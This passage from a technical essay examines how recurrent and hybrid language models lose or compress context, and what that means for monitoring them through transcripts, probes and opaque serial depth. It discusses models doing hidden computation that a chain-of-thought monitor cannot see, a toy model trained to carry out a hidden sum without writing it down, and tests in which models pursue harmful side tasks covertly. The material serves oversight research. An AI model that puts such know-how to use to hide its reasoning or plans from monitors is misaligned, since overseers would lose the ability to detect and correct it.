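Another reply is that transformers also ignore text they could retrieve. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) fine-tuned a small transformer to rely on hints that gave away the answer. When the model relied on a hint in a maths problem, its final answer contradicted the last step of its written working 79 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. The working was still in the cache. Someone who predicts a transformer's behaviour by assuming that it uses everything in its transcript will therefore also make errors.

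A reminder or a better question may get a transformer to use text it has ignored, but a purely recurrent model that has completely lost a fact can't recover it unless someone supplies it again.

### Two transcripts that lead to the same state

Suppose one transcript begins with a user who is allergic to penicillin and another with a user who is allergic to latex. The next fifty pages are identical, and a purely recurrent model ends both in the same state. If the same text is then added to both, the model gives the same probabilities for what comes next. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, state more generally that, under recurrent updates, two histories of the same length that reach the same state share every later state if they continue identically.

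The merger makes the model easier to predict for anyone who knows about it, because a person with only the last fifty pages can now predict its behaviour as well as someone who has read everything. A reader who assumes full memory would expect the two users to get different advice about penicillin, and would be wrong about at least one of them. The model may give dangerous advice, but it has no hidden knowledge of the allergy that it could act on later.

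Exact mergers are probably rare in ordinary text, and near-mergers are more common. If the probability of any next-token event never differs by more than δ between the two states, the allergy can change the probability of any event over the next T tokens by at most Tδ. With δ = 0.0001, the limit is 0.1 over a thousand tokens. A faint trace could therefore still matter in a long answer, though the real effect may be much smaller.

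In a hybrid, the state is everything that persists from one token to the next, including the attention cache. Kimi K3 would almost never end up in the same state after the two transcripts, because its cache would still hold different entries for "penicillin" and "latex".

A merger can also be harmless at first and cause errors later. One of Feng and Meng's examples is a program that reports how many of the last n bits are ones. Take n = 4 and the windows 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1. Both contain two ones, so a state that stores only the count is the same for both. If the next bit is 0, the first window becomes 0, 0, 1, 0 and the second becomes 0, 1, 1, 0. The correct counts are now one and two, but the program has to give the same answer in both cases.

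For a window of 1,000 bits, the count fits in ten bits. Keeping it exact takes about 1,000 bits of memory, because the program needs the value of each old bit when that bit leaves the window. Feng and Meng prove that tolerating a typical error of E reduces the main part of this memory requirement by a factor of 1 + E², up to constants. A model can therefore pass a test of its current output and still lack the information needed for the next update.

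### A question about a detail the model has lost

If a user asks for a phone number that has faded from the state, the model might spread its probability over many digits, give the number from a neighbouring entry because of crosstalk, or output a statement that it can't recall the number. A reader can't easily predict from the transcript which of these will happen.

Forgetting can make the output less predictable even for a replayer. If the state has completely lost a digit and the network gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1, the sampled digit carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of randomness. If the network had kept the digit and given it a probability of 0.99, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine, the randomness would be only 0.11 bits. Over a ten-digit number, the difference is about 32 bits. Examining the state would not help predict the lost digits, because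 it holds nothing about them. The replayer can still tell in advance that the answer will be random, because the next-token probabilities are nearly equal.

If crosstalk instead makes the network confident in a wrong number, giving it a probability of 0.99, the replayer can predict the answer almost perfectly, but a reader who trusts the phonebook will be surprised. The "fuzzy memory" that Waleffe and colleagues observed, with only some digits wrong, falls between these two extremes.

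### Forgetting that changes no prediction

Much of a text doesn't affect what comes next, so a state can drop it safely. Two histories are predictively equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies the same definition to states to separate harmless from harmful forgetting.

They describe the future through a collection of tests. A test w might feed in a particular text and check whether the next token is "yes". If φ_w(h) is the expected result from state h, then

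h ~ h′ when φ_w(h) = φ_w(h′) for every test w

A system can erase the difference between two states without changing its behaviour if the states are equivalent. Otherwise, erasing it changes the result of at least one test.

#### The parity example

Let a text consist of fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let the user ask at any point whether the number of ones so far is even. After 100 flips there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁰. Future flips are equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before, so the only part of the past that matters is whether the count is even or odd. This property is called parity. All histories of any length fall into two predictively equivalent classes, and one bit of state is enough:

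pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + xₜ, keeping only the remainder after division by 2

Starting from 0, the flips 1, 0, 1, 1 give the running parity p = 1, 1, 0, 1. After 100 flips, a state that stores only p has discarded 99 of the 100 bits in the text, yet p is enough to answer every question about the current parity correctly. If a model instead stored 99 of the flips and lost one, it could only guess the parity. The number of bits a state has forgotten is therefore a poor guide to how much worse its predictions are.

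Recurrent layers can store parity as a number that starts at 1 and changes sign at every 1 in the input. Mamba-2's decay factor is always positive, so it can't flip the sign by itself, but Mamba-3 can do so by rotating a pair of numbers through half a turn. Jiang's *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models* (2026) compares several architectures and reports that parity is concentrated in the late layers of Mamba and older recurrent networks, while transformers build it up gradually. The pattern reverses for a task with nested brackets, so knowing the architecture isn't enough to tell which layer holds such a summary.

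#### Summaries that are not exact

Most processes don't reduce to a few classes so neatly. Feng and Meng describe an alarm that depends on a hidden condition. It sounds 10 per cent of the time in one condition and 90 per cent in the other, and the condition changes with probability 0.2 at each step. Everything useful about the past fits into one number, the current probability of the high-alarm condition. If that probability starts at 0.5, one alarm raises it to 0.9. After allowing for a possible change of condition, the forecast for the next step is

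0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

This number can take very many values, but rounding it does little harm. Feng and Meng prove that, for processes of this kind, the number of bits needed to answer questions about any future event to within an error of ε is proportional to log(1/ε), no matter how far ahead the event is. Old rounding errors fade because the condition keeps changing. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* reports that even purely linear recurrent networks, with a softmax at the end, can come close to the best possible estimate.

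A noisy state can be corrected more reliably when it stores one of a few classes than when it stores a value from a continuous range. If the state stores parity as 1 or −1, a correction step can remove any error smaller than 1 by moving to the nearer value. Zhang and Xu tested this kind of correction on a machine with eight possible states, and the state error fell from 0.670 to 0.187. They also prove that no such step can undo every small error exactly in a memory that can hold any value in a continuous range.

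They also tested a state of three numbers, where one held a continuous memory and the other two held only noise. Removing the two noise directions left an error of 0.108 in the memory. Multiplying all three numbers by 0.78 at each step raised the error to 0.574. A recurrent layer that uses one decay factor for a whole head has a similar problem. In general, if the state has d dimensions and k of them matter for the future, exact correction can remove at most d − k independent directions.

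#### Why equivalence is hard to verify

The definition covers every possible future, but an overseer can test only some of them. A model may answer a thousand ordinary questions identically from two different states, yet respond differently after one unusual phrase. Zhang and Xu therefore give guarantees only for a declared list of tests and a declared range of states. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can certify a region of states that the data never reach.

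The number of trial outcomes needed rises steeply with the number of relevant dimensions. For four dimensions, the testing schedule that Zhang and Xu derive requires more than 10 billion. Their experiments used simulated pendulums, motion sensors and handwritten digits rather than language models, whose states probably have many more relevant dimensions.

Training does not guarantee that a model keeps what its users need. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) shows that a lossy encoding leaves next-token prediction no worse exactly when it preserves the distinctions that mattered in the training environment. Suppose two equally likely facts call for "yes" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model that merges them does best by predicting 0.5 for both, which adds 0.53 bits to its average loss at that token. If the situation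 comes up once in a million training tokens, merging the facts raises the overall loss by only about half a millionth of a bit per token, so training puts little pressure on the model to keep them distinct. The pressure to retain an unusual safety instruction could be just as weak, even if the instruction matters a great deal to the person who wrote it.

### Usable information

Shannon's measure of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message. If the encryption key is public, such an observer could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans, even though a person can read only the plain version.

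Their alternative restricts the observer to a family V of prediction methods, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain design. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the average loss of the best method in the family:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y | x)

Here f(y | x) is the probability that method f gives to the actual outcome y after seeing x. The usable information that X gives about Y is the reduction in this loss compared with having no input:

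I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, the usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller family, computing on X can increase the usable information, though it can never increase the mutual information. Decrypting a message does this, and a recurrent network's computation as it reads can too.

The effect is largest in the parity example. Let Y be the correct answer after 100 flips, and let the observer use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. No single flip is correlated with Y, so the best weights are all zero and the observer can only guess. Given the state, the observer can use the same method to predict Y as accurately as desired.

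| What the observer receives | Shannon information about Y | Information usable by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 flips | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The parity state | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The state in addition to the flips | 0 bits more | 1 bit more |

The last row of the table describes conditional usable information, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information (2026)* defines as what one variable offers a limited predictor beyond another. For a state S and a transcript X, it is

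I_V(S → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, S)

When the transcript and known weights determine the state, seeing the state adds no Shannon information. It can still add usable information, because the network has already done computation that the observer can't do. In the parity example, the computation is easy, and a person could work out the same bit from the text with a pencil. The advantage of seeing the state therefore depends on the observer and should shrink as the observer becomes more capable.

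Whether the transcript or the state is more useful also depends on what we want to know. Suppose a user mentions a penicillin allergy and the state later loses that fact. We can still learn about the allergy from the transcript, but not from the state. The state may nevertheless be more useful for predicting whether the model will recommend penicillin, because it may show that the fact has been lost.

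### Testing the transcript against the state

Conditional usable information gives a direct way to test whether forgetting hides behaviour from readers:

1. A recurrent model generates many long transcripts. The researchers stop each one just before a behaviour they want to predict, such as whether the model will give the right phone number or obey an instruction from the opening.
2. They train a text-only transformer to predict the behaviour from the transcript. This is the baseline.
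3. They train a second copy on the same examples, with the recurrent state as an extra input.
4. They compare the average loss of the two predictors on new transcripts. The difference estimates I_V(S → Y | X).
5. They repeat the test on a transformer trained on the same data as the recurrent model, with its key-value cache in place of S.

Seeing a model's internal values may improve predictions for both target models, since those values can help a limited observer whatever the architecture. If this gain grows with the distance between a fact and its use, but only in the recurrent model, that would be evidence that the compressed state, unlike a cache, holds information that readers can't get from the transcript. If there is almost no gain at any distance, that would suggest a trained reader can work out from the text what the model has forgotten.

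The baseline needs access to the whole text, because a monitor with a small fixed memory would also forget parts of it. Feng and Meng prove a lower limit on the total error of any such predictor, which adds up token by token over a long answer. They also show that the per-token errors add up to the error for the whole answer only when the test uses text the target model generated, not ordinary web text.

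The probe and the text monitor also need the same training examples. Otherwise the probe may look better only because it learned from labelled cases. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second (2026)*, which studies when a recruited AI agent gives in, trains a simple word-frequency classifier on the same cases as its probes. Next-token probabilities would be another useful baseline, since they may already show how uncertain the model is.

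### The closest experiments

No published study appears to have run this comparison on a recurrent language model. The closest, *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026), tested four transformers with 12 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read an anecdote and a hint about which answer the user preferred, then judged whether the anecdote's writer had behaved badly. A monitor then predicted whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

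The monitor was a set of small additional weights that switched on after the exchange and read the model's key-value cache. The researchers trained separate monitors on the original cache and on caches from altered versions of the exchange. They scored each monitor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| What the monitor read | AUROC across the four models |
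|---|---|
| The original exchange | 0.96–0.98 |
| The same words in a different chat format | 0.95–0.97 |
| The same words with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| A paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 |

The original computation helped consistently but only slightly, by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt the "original" caches by replay, and these performed almost the same as the live caches. The advantage therefore came from information that an exact replay can provide.

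The advantage was often larger where a paraphrase changed how the model responded to the hint. Exact wording matters most in these cases, and a reader who follows only the meaning of a text is likely to miss its effect. The same may be true of recurrent models, since one redundant word strongly affected the phonebook results.

All the monitors in this experiment had the target model's weights, even when they read altered text, so the 0.014 doesn't measure the disadvantage of a reader who has only the transcript. The exchanges were also short, and forgetting would matter most in much longer texts. Each exchange had just two possible answers, and the models wrote no reasoning.

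Ferreira and colleagues compared monitors that read a model's written output with probes that read its internal numbers. They trained both on labelled examples and tested them on a different set of questions. For the model that wrote out its reasoning, the text monitor scored 0.89 on maths problems and the probe scored 0.91. On questions about social situations, the text monitor scored 0.64 and the probe 0.76. In maths, a contradiction between the working and the answer often reveals that the model used the hint. In the social questions, the model can write plausible support for whatever the hint suggests, so the text reveals less.

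Probing a model's internal numbers did not always help. For one model that reasoned in vectors instead of text, the probe scored 0.53 on the social questions, which is close to guessing. A monitor that read the model's answers scored 0.62. The study covers one small base model, whose tendency to follow hints the researchers had deliberately strengthened.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) is closer in form to the proposed test, because it adds hidden states to a predictor that already combines other signals to predict when a language model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. Hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but with only 135 groups of problems, the 95 per cent interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137. If the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, narrowing it to ±0.014, the largest advantage in Oldfield and colleagues' study,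 would take about 3,300 groups.

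## How much unwritten step-by-step computation the recurrence allows

The transcript, the weights and the starting state determine the recurrent state, but a model can still reach a result through steps that nobody can read. Suppose a prompt lists a thousand bank transfers and a recurrent model keeps a running balance as it reads. The state holds no hidden information, since anyone can work out each balance from the transcript, but the computation is hidden because the model writes none of the balances down. In principle, it could work out a harmful plan the same way.

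The amount of unwritten computation a model can do matters because many monitoring schemes rely on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. A monitor can count on finding the steps of a complicated plan there only if the model can't carry them out without writing them down.

In a transformer, attention reads what the layer below computed for the current and earlier tokens. Each step of an unwritten computation therefore uses up a layer, and after the last layer, a result can return to the first only through a written token. A recurrent layer also passes its state to the same layer at the next token, which doesn't use up a layer. In a million-token text, this appears to allow a chain of a million unwritten steps.

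### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to measure the longest such chain. They describe a network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds (four additions, then two, then one). Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

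Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four products in two rounds, and applies the activation function, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds in the same way but has no activation function, for a depth of 3 and a total of 9.

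A network can have many equivalent circuits, so its depth is that of the shallowest one:

depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (longest path in C)

The circuit can't be enormous, because otherwise a giant lookup table would make every network shallow. To measure a language model's opaque serial depth, we mark every point where the computation produces something people can read, such as a token. We then find the depth of the computation that leads to each marked point from earlier ones, and take the largest depth.

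Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds. For the transformer Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtain a bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps for a text of T tokens, so doubling T adds only 20 steps to the bound.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, which comes from Redwood Research, set these conditions for a model's output:

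- The model first learned to produce the output by imitating material that people can understand, including code and images.
- Developers have not added outputs without a human meaning, such as vectors or invented symbols.
- They have not modified the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data, for instance as a code for its activations.
- Training does not send gradients back through the output from later computation.

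A developer can check these conditions before training starts. However, the measure does not capture how ordinary later training changes the text. If reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning garbled, the depth stays the same.

Sheffield and colleagues also allow any operation on two 32-bit numbers to count as one step, and limit a circuit to 10²⁶ operations. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, compared with 4,490 in the earlier paper, so depths are comparable only within one method. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

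depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. A standard transformer with Kimi K3's 93 layers, vector length of 7,168 and maximum text length would have a depth of about 93 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,277.

### Why a linear recurrence is shallower than it looks

A recurrent layer seems to need one step per token, but a linear update has a shortcut. Consider a state of one number with the update hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ. Applying the first two updates gives

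h₂ = a₂(a₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

This is again a multiplication and an addition, so the updates (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) combine into a single update (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂). We can compute it without knowing h₀.

Combining updates in pairs gives the same final state for the halving example from the discussion of lossy compression, which ended at 1.625 after the text 1, 0, 1, 1. The first two updates, (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0), combine into (0.25, 0.5), and the last two combine into (0.25, 1.5). Combining these results gives (0.0625, 1.625), so a state that starts at zero ends at 1.625.

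Four tokens took two rounds. With eight tokens, the first round combines neighbouring updates into four updates, the second makes two and the third makes one. A text of 1,048,576 tokens takes 20 rounds. This procedure, called a parallel scan, can also produce the state after every token. Developers use it because it makes training fast.

The scan works only if every a and b is available before it starts. Mamba meets this condition because its gates depend on the layers below and not on the state they update. Each layer needs its own scan, so the number of rounds grows with the number of layers times log₂ T.

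DeltaNet replaces *a* with a matrix, so combining two updates requires a matrix multiplication. With keys of 128 numbers, each entry of the product is a sum of 128 terms, which takes eight steps: one multiplication and seven rounds of addition. At a million tokens, the scan would add roughly 20 × 8 = 160 steps per layer, compared with 89 for an entire layer of the standard transformer above. A better circuit might lower this rough estimate, but the matrix multiplications explain why delta-rule layers are deeper than Mamba's.

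A server generating text updates the state one token at a time, but this doesn't affect the depth, which depends only on the shallowest equivalent circuit. Depth measured this way could understate the reasoning of a system that works through sophisticated steps even though a shortcut to the same answers exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this in general, and suggest that experts may need to rule out unnatural circuits. The concern is weak for linear recurrences, because the shortcut is an ordinary rearrangement of the same arithmetic, and developers use such rearrangements in training.

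### Nonlinear updates and activation feedback

The shortcut disappears if the layer applies a nonlinear function to the state at every token. *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025) illustrates the difference with sin(x²). We have to compute x² before taking the sine, whereas two multiplications by constants merge into one. With the update hₜ = tanh(aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ), the formula for the final state gets longer with every token.

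Rounding leaves a finite number of possible states, so in theory we could write each nonlinear update as a table and combine the tables in pairs, but the tables would exceed the limit on circuit size. One Kimi K3 head at 16 bits per number has a state of 262,144 bits, so each table would need 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ rows.

Nonlinear updates made older recurrent networks deep but also slow to train. Mamba and RWKV drop this nonlinearity so that they can be trained in parallel. Arike therefore judged in 2025 that their unwritten computation was not substantially deeper than a transformer's, and was not worried about them.

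Models that feed activations back as input, such as COCONUT, differ because each latent step adds the depth of the whole network. According to Sheffield and colleagues, a thousand such steps would make the model a thousand times as deep as a single pass.

COCONUT was a small demonstration built on GPT-2. Arike reports that on school mathematics problems it needed an average of 8.2 passes through the network, compared with 25 for a version that wrote out its reasoning. COCONUT was less accurate, scoring 34.1 per cent against 42.9 per cent for the other version.

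Huginn, another experimental model, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Normally, it starts the block from fresh random values at each token, which limits a chain of unwritten computation to 132 layers. It can also start from the previous token's final vector, which removes this limit. Arike found no sign that this mode improved Huginn's results.

Some models, such as ParaTTT, update part of their weights by gradient descent while they read. Sheffield and colleagues count each such update as added depth by default, though they consider this debatable. DeltaNet also takes a gradient step at every token, but the small model it trains is a single matrix, so the update is linear and the scan still works.

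| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | With the logarithm of text length |
| Mamba | With the logarithm of text length, plus the scan |
| DeltaNet | As for Mamba, but each round of the scan is a matrix multiplication |
| Nonlinear recurrent layers | In proportion to text length |
| COCONUT | By one full pass per latent step |
| Unreadable memory kept between sessions | Without a limit set by the length of one text |

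### How concerning Kimi K3's depth is

Sheffield and colleagues classify the increase in depth from Mamba and DeltaNet as moderate. They found that Kimi K3 has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers, and consider this "somewhat concerning" for oversight. They would probably be more concerned if Moonshot AI had reached the same depth by stacking layers. That distinction seems right, because the extra steps in the scan only multiply and add quantities the layer has already computed, whereas an additional layer applies new learned weights and nonlinear functions.

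In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token. On that trend, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years, so even an architecture change that only doubles depth would equal three to four years of scaling. Switching to latent reasoning would have a much larger effect.

The measure also makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a transformer, appear unusually deep, because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation procedures, adding 12,200 steps in total. Each procedure handles just 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could hardly support a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest weighting each path by the amount of computation on it.

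Much computation can also happen in parallel. If many agents that already reason in vectors start exchanging vectors instead of text, depth may increase only slightly, but far more unreadable computation becomes connected. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose tracking the total computation between readable points as well as depth.

Depth also measures only how much a model could compute without writing it down, and the model may use less. In a comment on Arike's post, nostalgebraist argues that a model capable of deeper unwritten computation may still write as much reasoning as before and use the extra depth on harder problems. A recurrent state also limits how many intermediate results the model can keep, while a transformer can look up each one in its cache. Arike replies that among equally capable models, the one that can do the least in a single pass is still preferable, because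 it is less able to form a deceptive plan unseen.

Sheffield and colleagues expect low depth to help mainly against plans that need many dependent steps, such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company. They acknowledge that a model could do some harmful things without much silent reasoning.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot track

Complexity theory provides examples of what shallow networks can't compute. Several involve state tracking, working out the current situation from a list of changes. Suppose five balls, numbered 1 to 5, lie in the matching positions. If we swap the contents of positions 1 and 3, and then those of 3 and 5, ball 5 ends up in position 3. If we make the same swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in position 1. To track the balls through a long list of swaps, a model has to combine rearrangements whose order matters.

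*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that S4 and Mamba have the same kind of limit as transformers, even though a recurrent state looks ideal for the five-ball problem. If a widely believed conjecture is true, none of these models can solve the problem for lists of every length with a fixed number of layers.

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve when each gate can count any number of inputs. NC¹ contains those that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe the conjecture that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰. If so, combining rearrangements of five objects is one of them, because it is among the hardest problems in NC¹.

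The proof shows that S4 and Mamba stay inside TC⁰. Unrolling the update, with Aₖ for the matrix that acts on the old state at token k, gives

hᵢ = Σⱼ (Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼxⱼ

A TC⁰ circuit can add up the terms, and it can also compute the products in brackets for both S4 and Mamba. In S4, A is the same at every token, so each product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, A depends on the token but is diagonal, so each product splits into separate products of ordinary numbers. Stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the circuit's depth fixed. The proof lets the number of digits in each value grow with the logarithm of the text length, so it doesn't depend on crude rounding.

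The limit affects some ordinary tasks. If a chess record gives only the starting and target squares of each move, tracking the pieces is as hard as tracking the balls. Standard notation, which names the piece, may make it easier. The same difficulty arises when people in a story keep trading coins, or when a program keeps swapping the entries of a list.

Merrill and colleagues trained small models on three problems, each of which involves combining a list of actions drawn from 60 possibilities. They measured how many layers a model needed to get over 90 per cent of whole sequences right. A nonlinear recurrent network needed only one layer at every length tested. On the two problems where order matters, S4, Mamba and the transformer needed more layers as the lists got longer. One of these two problems is inside TC⁰, so training evidently fails to find some solutions that the proof doesn't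 rule out. S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer and often needed fewer, which suggests they are better at approximate tracking.

### Designs that escape some of the limits

An update that can only shrink old content can't track parity. Suppose the input is 1, 1, 1, 1 and each 1 triggers the update hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + 1, starting from 0. The states are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. Once rounding makes successive states equal, the layer can't distinguish an odd count from an even one. With hₜ = −hₜ₋₁ + 1, the states are 1, 0, 1, 0, so the state gives the parity at any length.

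*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) proved that a linear recurrent model with finite precision and any fixed number of layers can't compute parity at every length if all the eigenvalues of its update matrices are positive or zero. This covers DeltaNet in its usual form, where the write strength β stays between 0 and 1. Under the same restriction, a single KDA update has no negative eigenvalues, so a model made only of KDA layers couldn't compute parity at every length either.

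The remedy is to let Mamba's decay factors range from −1 to 1, and DeltaNet's β from 0 to 2. This costs no extra computation. Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested them on up to 256. In these scores, 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy, and each is the best of three runs:

| Model and range of eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
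| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba, 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Negative eigenvalues alone are not enough for counting in threes, because with real eigenvalues and a constant input, a rounded state eventually settles on one value or alternates between two. Counting in threes requires something like a rotation by a third of a turn, which corresponds to complex eigenvalues. Mamba-3 can perform such rotations. However, the order of two rotations applied to the same pair of numbers does not affect the result. Merrill and colleagues extend their proof to matrices that a single change of coordinates makes diagonal, and a similar argument probably shows that Mamba-3 is within TC⁰.

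Delta-rule layers can go further because their updates mix the channels of the state. With β = 2, the matrix I − βkkᵀ is a reflection. If k = (1, −1)/√2, this matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps two numbers. The order of such swaps matters, as it does with the balls. Rearranging five items can take up to four swaps, but DeltaNet can make only one per token. *DeltaProduct* (2025) removes this restriction by taking several delta-rule steps per token.

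Grazzi and colleagues prove that layers with enough such steps can recognise any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a finite number of states can recognise. In the worst case, the number of layers their construction needs grows exponentially with the number of states. They also see promise in combining reflections with ordinary decay, as Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 do. A decay factor of zero can clear a state of n numbers in one step, while the product form needs n factors to do so.

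Experimental results again differed from the theory. A one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range fully learned the five-item problem when each token swapped at most two items. When a token could stand for any rearrangement, every model failed before reaching 30 tokens. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens let a five-layer DeltaNet reach about 200 tokens, or 50 rearrangements. Grazzi and colleagues also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet with the wider range, which was about as good as the original at general language modelling and better at predicting code and mathematics.

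These designs can track more than a transformer can, but they don't restore the sequential depth of older recurrent networks, which grew by a step with each token. Their updates are still linear, so a parallel scan can combine a thousand swaps in ten rounds of matrix multiplication.

### A hidden sum in a toy model

A toy test shows how much mixing channels matters for unwritten computation. A model reads words such as "two", "double" and "one". Its visible task is to add up the number of letters modulo 5 (keeping only the remainder after division by 5) and write down each intermediate result. Its hidden task is to carry out the instructions in the words, also modulo 5, and write down only the final value.

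For "two, double, one", the model writes the letter totals 3, 4 and 2. The hidden value starts at 0 and goes to 2, then 4, then 0. Of these hidden values, only the final 0 appears in the output, so the network has to hold the 2 and the 4 internally.

The experimenter trained a 4-layer transformer and a 4-layer Mamba on this task, starting with single words and adding longer lists as the models improved. Mamba did worse than the transformer, although it was expected to do better because of its recurrence.

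The likely reason is that Mamba's recurrence updates each channel of the state separately. Suppose the state has one channel for each of the five possible values. When the value is 2 and the next word is "double", the layer has to switch channel 2 off and channel 4 on, but channel 4 receives no information about channel 2. The model learned the task after the experimenter let channels mix in the recurrence. Removing the nonlinear function that followed the mixing made the results slightly better, so the model needed the mixing and not the nonlinearity.

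This fits the theory. A single matrix can represent "double" by moving each channel's contents to the right place, and a scan can combine such matrices. Repeatedly adding 1 is counting modulo 5, which Mamba can't do for sequences of arbitrary length because its decay factors are positive.

The models in this test were tiny, learned one artificial task, and were rewarded directly for the hidden answer. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether a large language model would start to reason silently without such a reward. The transformers also used their depth poorly, needing about three more layers for each additional word. The modified Mamba was too slow for practical use, which seemed reassuring at the time. But delta-rule layers now mix channels efficiently, although in their usual form they can't make exact swaps.

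### What developers could disclose

Anyone can calculate the depth of Kimi K3 because its architecture is public. For closed models, outsiders depend on what companies disclose. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a possible contributing cause, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

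Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for regular, independently verified reports on depth. These would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Interviews with employees, along with a way for employees to report false statements, could be enough to verify the reports without access to the architecture. Companies could also reveal less about their designs by giving depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by the same method.

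Because depth is only a proxy, the proposal also asks companies to test monitoring directly. In one test, researchers prompt or train a model to complete a harmful side task without revealing it in its chain of thought, and outside experts examine the unredacted results. For hybrids such as Kimi K3, such tests could show how much of the additional depth a model uses to hide its reasoning. Companies would also publish a policy explaining which architectures they consider risky and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

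## Transformer interpretability methods applied to recurrent models

Besides testing a model's written reasoning, researchers can examine the numbers inside the network, but they developed most of their tools for this on transformers. Whether such a tool works on a recurrent model depends mainly on which numbers it uses.

Recurrent models, like transformers, have a residual stream, so tools that read or change it need little adaptation. Other tools inspect attention weights to trace how information moves between tokens. A recurrent layer never computes these weights, and its state has no separate entry for each token, so researchers have to reconstruct the weights from the update formula.

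### Lenses, probes and steering vectors

The logit lens shows which next token a model would favour if it stopped at a middle layer. It takes the residual stream xₗ at that layer and applies the model's last two steps, which are normalisation and multiplication by the unembedding matrix U. This matrix turns a vector into one score per vocabulary token:

scores = Norm(xₗ)U

Middle layers may represent information differently from the last layer, and the logit lens then gives poor guesses. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix Wₗ and a vector bₗ. Training adjusts both until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones:

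scores = Norm(Wₗxₗ + bₗ)U

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and uses it to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples. An accurate probe shows that the information is available at that point in the network, but the model may not use it.

Steering vectors change what a model does. Researchers run the model on examples of a behaviour and on examples of its opposite, then subtract the average residual streams:

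v = mean(xₗ | behaviour) − mean(xₗ | opposite)

Adding a multiple of v to the residual stream should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make the behaviour less likely.

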